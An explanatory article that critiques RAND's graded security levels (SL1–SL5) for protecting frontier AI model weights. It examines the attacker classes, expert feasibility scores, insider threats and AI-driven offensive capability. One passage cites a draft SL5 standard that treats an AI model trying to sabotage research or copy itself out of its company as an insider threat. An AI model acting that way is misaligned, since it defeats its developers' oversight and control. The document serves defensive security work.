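# Criticisms and limits of graded security levels for AI

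## What a graded security level for AI is

A graded security level for AI is a numbered step on a scale of protection. The number roughly indicates the strongest class of attacker that the protection should stop. The best-known scale has five steps, Security Level 1 to Security Level 5 (SL1 to SL5). The American non-profit research organisation RAND introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and AI companies and security researchers now use its numbers to describe how well a developer guards its models, or how well it ought to. The scale grades only this protection, and RAND leaves it to others to judge how dangerous a model is and therefore which level it needs.

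### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a finished model's abilities are stored in them. The largest models' weights take up terabytes. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers also need training data and considerable technical know-how.

A thief who copies the file skips all of this. To run the model, he also needs computing power and the architecture, meaning the structure of the model before training begins. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

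Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's control. A company that offers its model over the internet can train it to refuse certain requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, warns that anyone who obtains or alters the weights may be able to remove those safeguards. The owner may not notice the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place, as the trade publication SecurityWeek noted in its June 2024 coverage of the RAND report. No one can recall a leaked file. RAND counted at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, as permanently leaked by 2024, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

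### Why anyone wanted a scale

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a safety policy built on if-then commitments, which require the company to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model passes a certain threshold of ability. Other developers followed with similar policies. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists weight security as an element of 11 such policies.

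RAND observed in 2024 that the policies containing these if-then commitments often specified which attackers a model should withstand but gave no concrete plan for withstanding them. General security standards did not supply one either. The best known, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in the US, lets each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thinks that is reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a theft could harm everybody else, because two companies can have very different ideas of what "robust" means. RAND wanted developers and policymakers to share a vocabulary with the same technical definitions.

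### The five levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each security level corresponds to one class.

- **SL1** is a system that "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1). The class takes in hobbyist hackers, and also more experienced ones who attack at random.
- **SL2** is a system that can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2), meaning attacks of moderate effort or with no particular target.
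- **SL3** is a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3). Well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees all belong here.
- **SL4** is a system that can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4), such as intelligence agencies able to run operations of this kind more than 100 times a year.
- **SL5** is a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the attacks to which the world's leading cyber powers give top priority (OC5). Even the strongest states run only a handful of these.

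A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but SL5 is defined by whether someone could plausibly claim that the system thwarts them, and that claim could be wrong.

RAND does not explain the change where it gives the definitions, but its interviews suggest a reason. The 32 experts it consulted largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from believing that the measures listed for SL3 would already stop every attacker to believing that no system could ever be a serious hurdle to an OC5 operation. "Can likely thwart" would have been hard to defend to anyone who held the latter view. RAND (2024) concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and its summary suggested that the missing measures might take something like five years to develop and deploy.

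Restatements of the levels do not always keep these hedges. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a technical paper on catching weights as they leak out through a model's answers, reproduces all five definitions with the qualifiers intact. Its stated goal is to move a system from SL3 towards SL4 by stretching the time a covert theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to write requirements for the top level, drops "be claimed to" and "most", and describes SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations". *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL5 as roughly meaning that you are the priority target of a state's hackers, without saying whether the attack succeeds. RAND also omits the hedges at the start of the chapter that defines the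 levels, where it glosses SL5 as a system "protected from" such operations.

### How a level comes about

RAND's team worked from the attackers towards the defences.

The RAND team began with the five classes of attacker, ranked on a single scale by resources and skill (a simplification that RAND acknowledges). It then listed 38 attack vectors, the distinct ways someone could reach the weights, in nine categories. They range from password guessing and unpatched software to bribery, planting a job candidate and, at the extreme, military takeover. The team found evidence that most had been used against some digital system. It also included a few that experts vouched for from non-public knowledge, and several specific to AI that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely.

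The experts then estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed for each pairing of the 38 vectors with the five attacker classes, giving 190 feasibility scores on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). For example, according to RAND's press release (2024), an amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most sophisticated state would have a chance above 80 per cent.

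The goal of each level is to protect against the corresponding attacker class, so SL3 is whatever protection suffices against OC3. The team used the scores in the last step, to assign protective measures to levels. A measure against a given vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. For example, if amateurs cannot realistically exploit the machine-learning software, SL1 does not need a defence against that, and the defence enters at the first level whose attackers can. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so by this rule the defences against them appear only in the top two levels.

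The rule does not fully determine the lists. Measures interact, and a sound design needs several layers in case one fails, so RAND adjusted the lists over repeated rounds of consultation and admits that no strict formula produced them. For example, RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It justifies the four by saying that states hold large stocks of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. That explains why SL4 needs more layers than SL3, but neither four nor eight can be derived from the scores.

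The resulting list for a level is what RAND calls its benchmark system. (The word has nothing to do here with the tests that measure what a model can do.) The lists are cumulative, and they get expensive quickly:

- At SL1 a company uses multifactor login, access logs and ordinary commercial security products.
- At SL2 it keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, encrypts them in transit and brings in outside reviewers.
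- SL3 adds a programme against insider threats, and authorised staff may touch the weights only through a restricted software interface.
- SL4 requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, as well as confidential computing, a technique for keeping the weights protected even while a processor is using them. RAND described it in mid-2024 as not yet ready for production.
- At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use, under protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material.

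### The goal and the benchmark system

Each level has a goal and a benchmark system. The goal is an outcome, such as a system that can likely thwart a criminal syndicate. The benchmark system is a set of measures that RAND, relying on its experts, estimates to be the minimum for that outcome. Much of the later argument about the scale comes from some people having the goal in mind and others the benchmark.

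A company can reach the goal without following the lists exactly, and RAND allows for this. It recommends using the lists to notice when a company consistently falls short of what experts expect, not when it does the same job slightly differently. More worryingly, a company can complete every item and still lose the weights because somebody left a second, less secure copy on another machine. RAND uses this example to show that strength in one area does not make up for a weakness in another.

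The experts RAND consulted disagreed about which measures meet which goal. The most optimistic view was that a company that has finished only the SL3 list has already met the goal of SL5, while the most pessimistic was that even finishing the entire SL5 list is not enough. The same measures could therefore meet goals two levels apart, depending on which expert is right.

"We are at SL3" can mean at least two things. It can mean that the company has done what is on RAND's list, which an auditor could check item by item. Or it can mean that an attack by a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee would probably fail, which is what the public cares about but which nobody can confirm with a checklist. The goals can stand for as long as the attacker classes make sense, but RAND expects the lists to need correction and offers them as information for security teams, not as a compliance regime.

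A footnote in Google's framework explains that "security level N" refers to RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes Google's phrase "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" as a vague qualifier. Both positions are reasonable, because RAND's lists of measures are only examples, but a reader who knows only that a company shares the goal of SL2 knows little about what it has done. RAND's press release adds to the confusion by calling the whole scale "five security level benchmarks", when "benchmarks" is RAND's name for the lists.

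### Who took it up, and what it covers

Google now uses RAND's levels to recommend protection for its riskier models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could, for example, automate AI research. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, part of the US defence act for 2026, Congress ordered a security framework for AI contractors that includes a clause on security levels.

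RAND built the scale for a narrower purpose than some of these uses might suggest. The report deals only with "theft, copying, or mimicry" of the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time. Mimicry presumably refers to two of the 38 attack vectors, model extraction and distillation. In model extraction, an attacker works out a model's parameters from its responses to queries, and in distillation, the attacker trains a second model on the first one's answers until it has similar abilities.

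RAND gives two reasons for covering only model weights. Weights are the most valuable single target, because they embody the data, the computing and the know-how. They are also easier to guard than other assets such as the architecture, which an engineer can memorize. A file of several terabytes is hard to smuggle out unnoticed, and most people who use the weights never need to read them in full.

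RAND describes several other security concerns as important but does not address them: keeping the architecture, training data and source code secret, preventing unauthorised changes to the model, keeping it available, preventing the misuse of legitimate access, and responding to a theft. Because of this limited scope, its list of attack vectors omits the poisoning of training data, and it omits prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input) unless the attack leads to running code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has since addressed one of these gaps by adapting the method to the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, with a separate five-step scale.

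The main objections to graded levels are these:

- One line from amateur to superpower may misplace attackers who differ in kind, insiders above all.
- The scores and lists rest on expert opinion, which diverged most about the strongest attackers, and a level does not give the probability that someone steals the weights in a given year.
- Companies may tick off measures without becoming safer, or claim a level without saying whether they mean the goal or the list.
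- Weights are only one asset. Rivals can take research know-how or copy a model through its answers, saboteurs can plant a backdoor, and the applications and agents built on a model have weaknesses of their own.
- People use the same five numbers as a vocabulary, as a planning target and as something close to a certificate, and the scale may not be fit for all three.

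## Whether attackers can be ranked on one scale

The security levels are ordered by the strength of the attackers they are meant to stop. SL4 is higher than SL3 only because an OC4 operation is stronger than an OC3 operation. If nobody can say which of two attackers is stronger, the systems built to stop them can't be ranked by level either.

### How RAND builds the scale

RAND names five ways in which attackers differ: funding, expertise, workforce size, infrastructure, and existing access to the target. It simplifies these into one scale that it calls monotonic, meaning that each class by definition has all the capacities of the classes below it. It does this because companies want to add protection in steps as their models become more capable, which requires classes of attackers that also get stronger in steps. RAND tells readers to pick the class that best fits the operation they fear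 and to adapt their defences where the fit is poor.

The classes describe operations, so the same people can appear in several of them. A capable group on a low-priority job, for example, counts only as OC2. Each definition is also a ceiling: it takes in operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a reference team. These are the reference teams in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*:

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
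|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, outsiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, insiders | Far less expertise than the outsiders | Not specified | Far fewer resources than the outsiders | Significant access to sensitive resources |
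| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

The steps between attacker classes are uneven. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. A company that moves from SL1 to SL2 prepares for an opponent with $9,000 more to spend, while the move from SL4 to SL5 adds $990 million. Suppose an agency puts 300 people and $50 million into one theft. That is too big for OC4, so only SL5 covers it, even though $50 million is a twentieth of the OC5 ceiling. No level describes a company that could stop this operation but not a billion-dollar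 one.

The budgets also understate what states can do. OC3 and OC4 both work out at $100,000 per person, and they differ mostly in things the operation's budget does not cover, such as existing infrastructure and legal cover. RAND similarly notes in discussing cost estimates that a state reusing tools it already owns pays much less for one more attack than the full cost of developing it.

### What a single ranking requires

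Attackers can be ranked on one scale only if, for any two of them, one is at least as strong as the other on every factor. Mathematicians call this a total order. If attacker A has more money and attacker B has more access, neither ranks above the other, and the attackers form only a partial order.

Whether attackers can be ranked matters because people want to infer from a security level that if a system stops one attacker, it also stops weaker ones. Every route into a system requires some minimum of money, skill, staff, infrastructure and access, and an attacker gets in if he meets all the requirements of at least one open route. An attacker who is at least as strong as another on every factor can use any route the other can. So a system that stops the stronger attacker also stops the weaker one, and the company does not need to check separately. If each attacker is stronger on some factor,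 stopping one does not show that the system would stop the other.

RAND's outside attackers can be ranked on one scale, because the number of people, time, money and infrastructure never decrease from one row of its table to the next. Some real outsiders don't fit this order, such as a highly skilled individual with $500 or a rich company that hires mediocre hackers. But money buys skill and staff, so the factors tend to rise together, and one scale is a decent approximation for outsiders.

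Prior access is different because the people who have it often have little money or skill compared with other attackers. For example, an employee who knows nothing about hacking and has no budget may have an account that can read the weights, while ten professional hackers with $1 million and several months may have no way in.

- **Company A** has excellent defences against the internet, but fifty employees can copy the weights to a portable drive.
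- **Company B** lets employees use the weights only through an interface that does not allow copying. However, one of its public servers has a flaw that a team of experts would find after a few months.

Suppose an employee can rob company A but not company B, while a group of hackers can rob company B but not company A. Which attacker is stronger then depends on the target, and which company is more secure depends on the attacker.

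### Insiders and outsiders in one class

RAND puts both of these attackers in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment. It does not claim that they are equally strong, and the measures against them only partly overlap. Its SL3 list therefore includes the measures against both. Companies A and B would each fall short of SL3, for opposite reasons.

This is a sensible answer, but it means the scale ranks outsiders by their strength and insiders by the cost of defending against them. An employee with an amateur's money and skills counts as OC3 rather than OC1 because she has a login. SL2 does not cover her, and RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that meets SL2 could therefore be able to stop a professional hacker with $10,000 but still lose its model weights to a disgruntled employee who spends nothing.

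The union also leaves a gap when insiders and outsiders cooperate. Suppose the interface to the weights has a flaw that can only be reached from inside the company's network. Hackers who know how to exploit the flaw but cannot reach it could pay an employee, who could not exploit it alone, to plug in a device, and the attack would succeed. A defence that stops the hackers and the employee when each acts alone may therefore fail when they work together. Such cooperation is plausible, since the experts RAND consulted gave OC3 attackers a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding through bribery against an ordinary technology company. RAND partly covers the case by telling companies at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, and by asking for two independent layers of security.

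Ranking attackers on one scale requires that a foreign intelligence agency, ranked above an insider, can do everything the insider can. RAND builds this into its definition, but in practice the agency first has to get access by recruiting, blackmailing or planting someone. RAND's experts gave a standard state operation (OC4) a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding at bribery, and only about even odds of planting a job candidate. A senior researcher already has that access. So a system might stop most OC4 operations and still fail against one determined employee, which is also why it matters when a company excludes some insiders from the standard it claims to meet.

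Work on the top security level suggests that access needs its own scale. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds five "sensitivity levels" for staff, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on what each person can access. Monitoring and vetting increase with the level, with vetting ranging from baseline checks to verified interviews with the person and their references. Critical operations on the most sensitive models need authorisation from two people.

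The same draft covers an attacker missing from RAND's table, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. It treats such a model as a "distinct form of insider threat". The model has no money or staff, but it may have a great deal of access and skill. The draft says that defences against states substantially overlap with defences against such a model, and it does not yet include any measures specific to the model. The overlap is plausible for physical limits on how fast data can leave, which work the same way whoever is sending the data, but it is hard to see for background checks.

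### The state on its own soil

Access also depends on where the attacker and the target are. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder than this analysis implies for companies based in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home.

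An agency with a given budget and staff is a stronger attacker against a company in its own capital than against one on another continent. At home, it may be able to search an office, put pressure on a supplier or detain an engineer, without the methods that make a foreign operation expensive. RAND has no separate class for this attacker. Two companies in different countries could therefore complete the same SL4 list and face quite different risks, and a reader could not tell this from the level alone.

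The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the top of the scale, lists as an open question whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, such as classified contracts or new legal powers. Accepting such help makes it harder for foreign states to steal from a company, but probably makes it easier for the company's own government to do so.

### Strong attackers and simple methods

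Another objection is that highly ranked attackers may use simple methods. In late November 2023, a Russian state hacking group broke into Microsoft by password spraying, which means trying a few popular passwords on many accounts. The group got in through an old account on a test system. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and identified the group as one it calls Midnight Blizzard (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's longer report for other companies' security teams adds that the test account had no multifactor login and that the US and UK governments attribute the group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service (Microsoft, 2024).

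The next steps took more knowledge. The group found an old test application that still had elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate systems, used it to set up malicious applications, and gave itself a role that allowed access to mailboxes. It made few login attempts and sent them through household internet connections, which made blocking suspicious addresses ineffective. It took emails and documents from accounts that included those of senior leaders and members of the security and legal teams. Microsoft at first said it had no evidence that the group had reached source code or AI systems. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*, the company later revealed that the group had accessed source code repositories and internal systems.

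The state began with a method an amateur could try and continued with one that most amateurs could not carry out, as one would expect from an attacker that takes the easiest route available. Using a rare software flaw risks exposing it, so an agency that can get in with a guessed password has good reason to save the flaw for later. The operation's class describes the most the attacker could do and does not predict which methods it will use.

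The state intrusions that companies detect and describe are probably the cruder ones, so they don't show that states mostly use simple methods. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they know of never became public.

RAND's framework answers this objection well because its lists are cumulative. A company at SL4 also has the multifactor login listed under SL1, so the guessed password would not have been enough. Under the framework, a company preparing for attacks by states needs such basic defences as well as exotic ones.

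The reply depends on the measures covering everything, though, and Microsoft's problem was an old account to which an existing rule had not been applied. Microsoft said its current policy would require multifactor login if the same team set up the same test system today. RAND anticipates this problem, advising that the most important concern at SL2 is to leave no blind spots.

For some assets, the attacker's class hardly matters. RAND reports in its 2026 study of algorithmic insights that experts rated getting the secrets through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. For example, an attacker doesn't need a state's resources to learn secrets from an engineer who talks too freely.

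### Why the ranking drifts

RAND defines the attacker classes mainly by the people, time, money and equipment that go into an operation. What an attacker can achieve with these resources changes over time, and AI tools are now changing it quickly.

The clearest evidence comes from two studies that used the same tests. The earlier one, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, reports a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. To measure how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers, the trial had 157 people attempt cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The help was statistically insignificant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges, although they had eight hours and chatbots based on the best models of August 2025.

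Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer by themselves. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote simple prompts without any meaningful security knowledge and otherwise only dealt with stuck processes. This is well within the means of RAND's OC1 attacker, an amateur with several days and $1,000.

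This result is limited because nobody was defending the target systems, and the researchers expect that realistic tests will need defenders who notice an attack and respond. The comparison also changes both the model and the tool, because the participants had older models and had to carry out the steps themselves. But for the security levels it does not matter which of the two caused the improvement, since an amateur can now have both.

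Stronger systems than these already existed. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, did significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. A security adviser quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* said the institute estimates that offensive capability doubles every four months. Nobody has shown how many doublings it takes to turn an OC1 operation into an OC2 operation, so we can't use this estimate to date that shift. But it suggests that a scale from mid-2024 is out of date.

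RAND's SL1 list asks for "moderately frequent" software updates, SL2 for frequent ones and SL3 for very frequent ones. This grading made sense when amateurs had to wait for someone else to write a program that exploits a newly announced flaw. According to Sperisen and colleagues, Claude Code can now write and run such programs on request, and they think it is reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. A company that keeps updating at the SL1 pace could therefore still match RAND's list but no longer meet the level's goal of stopping amateurs.

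RAND wrote that its feasibility scores described the present and that some might change substantially. It marked seven of the 38 attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including password guessing and tricking staff, but not exploiting unpatched software. The 2026 report on algorithmic insights reprints the definitions of the five attacker classes unchanged, including their budgets. That is defensible, because an amateur with $1,000 belongs in the same class even if that money now buys a more capable attack. But it means that any change in what attackers can do has to be handled by revising the lists of security measures.

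Whether drift also changes the order of the classes depends on which attackers gain most. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that AI lets people carry out attacks without the skill they used to need, but notes that the same tools work better in skilled hands. *Frontier AI is empowering the least capable cyber actors*, an article from the security company Irregular, calls the implications for top-tier hackers "less clear" in the rest of its title. If the weakest attackers gain most, OC1 and OC2 may merge for practical purposes, since they differ in little besides expertise and a few thousand dollars. OC5 would remain far above them, because chatbots can't supply access accumulated over decades.

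Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone don't account for defenders' AI tools. A company that uses such tools to find and repair its own flaws may keep or even improve its security level, while a company that does nothing gets no such benefit. A claimed level should therefore include a date.

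## How expert judgement becomes five levels

To choose its defences, a company needs a judgement of what each class of attacker can do, not just a ranking of attackers. States hide most of their operations, so RAND asked people who might know, turned their answers into scores and used the scores to sort defences into levels.

### Whom RAND asked

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report (its concluding chapter says 31). They were:

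- eight senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- six other senior staff at those companies
- four independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies
- six information security specialists from the national security side of government
- six prominent experts from the information security industry
- two experts on insider threats

Fourteen of the 32 experts worked for the kind of company the scale grades. They know the systems better than anyone else, but they would have to work under any strict measures. RAND reports that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. It does not say which group objected, so a reader can't tell whether self-interest played any part.

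The experts first estimated feasibility on the scale from 1 to 5. RAND then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 attack vectors, because RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong.

This is an efficient way to catch mistakes, but an expert who leaves a score alone may agree with it or may know nothing about it. People's estimates also tend to move towards a number they have already seen. The methods chapter does not give the number of opinions behind each score, so readers can't tell whether twenty people argued over a score or three people glanced at it.

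Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single numbers, so RAND presents the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not as mathematical averages. The team also threw out claims that clearly contradicted the evidence, such as the claim that a class of attacker could not carry out an attack its members had already carried out several times. This is sensible, but it mostly corrects underestimates of attackers, because a lack of known cases can't refute the claim that an attack is feasible.

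RAND still thinks the assessments may well be too low. It assumes there are attack vectors its experts have never heard of. It also found that even some senior security experts did not know of certain tools or presumed they could not work.

### What a score means

Each score stands for a range of probabilities. A note to RAND's table of scores explains that 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. This agrees with the example of the amateur in RAND's press release. Here are five of the 38 rows, with the level at which the assignment rule would introduce a defence:

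| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence enters at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks, such as reading secrets from a device's stray emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

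So that the experts would all answer the same question, RAND defined what they were estimating in terms of a single operation, at the time of the interviews, against an average technology company with only the SL1 measures. The scores therefore show which attacks work against a weakly defended company, but not how those attacks would fare against one that has finished the SL3 list. This means they can't confirm that the SL3 list achieves the goal of SL3. For that, RAND relied on the experts' opinion of the lists.

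Vectors meant only to defeat a particular defence are an exception. For these, the experts had to assume that the company has the defence. The scores for breaking into protected hardware, for example, apply to a company that owns such hardware. The rows of the table therefore don't all describe the same victim.

An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Taking over a random company device with no useful permissions would not count. So a score of 4 for bribery by OC3 attackers means the experts think a bribe would probably bring such a group closer to the weights, not that the group would probably steal them.

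The scores also mix ability with willingness. RAND asked for the chance that the weakness exists and that the attacker can exploit it and is willing to do so given the costs and risks. This presumably explains why a military takeover scores only 2 for the strongest states, which could overrun an office building if they wanted to. Willingness depends on how much the weights are worth to the attacker, so if models become more valuable, some of these scores should rise even if no attacker becomes more capable.

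Finally, each score represents the member of the class who is best at that attack. This matters most for OC3, where the best briber may be a criminal syndicate and the person best placed to walk up to a server may be an employee. The OC3 column thus describes a composite attacker stronger than any real one, which is a cautious choice. However, the note to RAND's table says the scores refer to "a single arbitrary actor" from the class. An arbitrary disgruntled employee is much less capable than the best member of OC3 at most of these attacks, so the two descriptions can't both be right. The first, from RAND's longer explanation, is probably the one to trust, because RAND says it gave those definitions to the experts.

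### The line at 20 per cent

RAND's rule assigns a defence to the first level whose attackers score above 1, so it uses very little of the table. The defence enters at SL3 whether OC3 scores 2 or 5 for bribery. Only the boundary between 1 and 2, set at a 20 per cent chance of success, affects the assignment.

RAND describes vectors that score 1 as "likely infeasible" for the class in question, which is a strange label for an attack that might work one time in five. A score of 1 covers both attacks that would almost never succeed and attacks that a determined group would be willing to try, and under the rule a company needs no defence against either.

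For a single attempt using one vector, the cut-off fits the goal of SL1 to SL4, which is a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers, because the company likely thwarts an attack that fails at least four times out of five. But attackers can choose between vectors and try again, and RAND itself points out that the total chance of success rises with the number of attempts.

A count of RAND's table shows how much lies below the line. Amateurs score 1 on 28 of the 38 vectors, OC2 attackers on 23, OC3 attackers on nine and OC4 attackers on one. By the rule alone, a company at SL3 would therefore have no specific defence against nine vectors:

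- backdoors that someone has deliberately planted in access control products
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- armed break-ins
- military takeover
- planting a job candidate
- gaining leverage over the organisation

RAND's text gives the number as eight, perhaps because the defence against a military takeover first appears at SL5, while the other eight first appear at SL4.

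OC3 includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, but the rule does not require an SL3 company to prepare for an armed break-in, because the experts gave the most capable OC3 attacker no more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at one.

RAND's lists are often better than the rule. RAND asks for guarded data centres at SL2, although evading physical access controls scores 1 for every class up to OC3. The insider threat programme at SL3 should also help against a planted employee. Sometimes the lists are weaker than the rule. Extra, badly protected copies of the weights score 2 even for amateurs, but RAND first calls for regulating and monitoring such copies at SL2. These departures fit RAND's admission that it followed no strict formula.

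The position of the line matters because many scores lie just above it. For 28 of the 38 vectors, the score that first triggers a defence is a 2. If the experts had set that score one point lower, the rule would have moved the defence up a level or, for a military takeover, off the scale. Conversely, the tests in which Claude Code solved every security challenge for a novice suggest that some of the 1s for amateurs should now be 2s, which would put the matching defences in SL1.

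### Where the experts agreed

The experts largely agreed about 15 digital attack vectors, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords. Their answers varied widely on another 18, which involve physical access, wiretaps and similar interception, suppliers, or human intelligence (bribery, extortion and planted staff). RAND attributes this variation to academics rarely studying these attacks, or to few groups using them. It singles out side-channel attacks and, as an exception among the digital vectors, direct access to zero-days at scale as drawing many differing opinions.

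The remaining five vectors are specific to AI, and most experts agreed that nobody knew how to score them. RAND thinks this uncertainty should be a major concern for anyone who wants assurances about security. It marked all five as liable to change very rapidly, and it left out some AI-specific defences, such as pruning a model, because there was little evidence that they work. The scores don't show this uncertainty. OC3 attackers get a 4 both for exploiting unpatched software, which is among the best understood attacks, and for making a model run malicious code through a prompt.

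Experts also agreed much more about attackers in OC1 to OC3 than about the stronger ones in OC4 and OC5. Similarly, they broadly agreed on the lists of measures for SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted the level slightly higher or lower, and some wanted to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5, they split fundamentally between those who thought the SL3 measures were enough and those who thought no measures would be.

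When experts differ only slightly, a compromise is usually close to what everybody thinks. At the top level, where the two views are extreme, a compromise produces a list that one side considers excessive and the other considers futile. Similarly, if half of a group thinks an attack almost always works and the other half thinks it almost never does, the middle score is 3, which stands for a probability that nobody in the group believes.

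Experts also disagreed about two measures that matter a lot in practice. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Experts also argued heatedly about limiting the rate at which data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some considered this an incredibly useful measure that would barely affect legitimate use, and others considered it useless and very harmful to legitimate use. RAND still lists hardware-enforced limits on output at SL4, so a company that adopts them is following one side of an open dispute.

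The experts agreed more about which measures belong on a list than about which contribute most to security. This is a problem for anyone with a limited budget, because two companies that have each finished 80 per cent of a list may differ greatly in how secure they are. However, the experts overwhelmingly agreed on two priorities, which many of them raised independently. These were modern, well-implemented basic infrastructure and, as the next strategic step, confidential computing. Their views on bribery and planted staff differed, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

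### A second attempt

RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights applied the method to a different asset, so it partly tests whether the pattern holds. The team consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in May 2025 and ten remotely. Participants filled in worksheets in advance, and the team interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The study's table of expertise lists four people in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research, which is few for a study of what AI researchers know.

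The 2026 study scored attacks differently from the 2024 report. Experts answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and the team combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. RAND does not explain the conversion in its account of the method. If the score reflects the share of experts who said yes, as seems likely, it measures how many experts think an attack is feasible, whereas the 2024 score measured how likely the attack was to succeed. If ten experts said yes and ten said no, the score would then be middling even if each of them was certain. A 3 in the 2026 study therefore does not mean the same as a 3 in the 2024 report, and the two scores are not comparable.

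The 2026 study also improved on the 2024 method by having experts rate how well defensive measures work, not only how feasible attacks are. The team calculated "gap scores" from the difference between the two ratings, and used them to find and adjust levels that were too weak or too strong.

Experts again converged on the two lowest levels, though the studies are not fully independent because they share a framework and some authors. This time RAND reported which groups disagreed. Some experts with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray emissions, was necessary or worth the cost. Most experts from the intelligence community considered it essential for defending against states.

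This suggests that some of the disagreement about strong attackers comes from differences in what people have seen. If so, taking the middle of their opinions gives too much weight to the people who know least. But intelligence officers may also overrate the methods they spent their careers on, and their evidence is mostly secret, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

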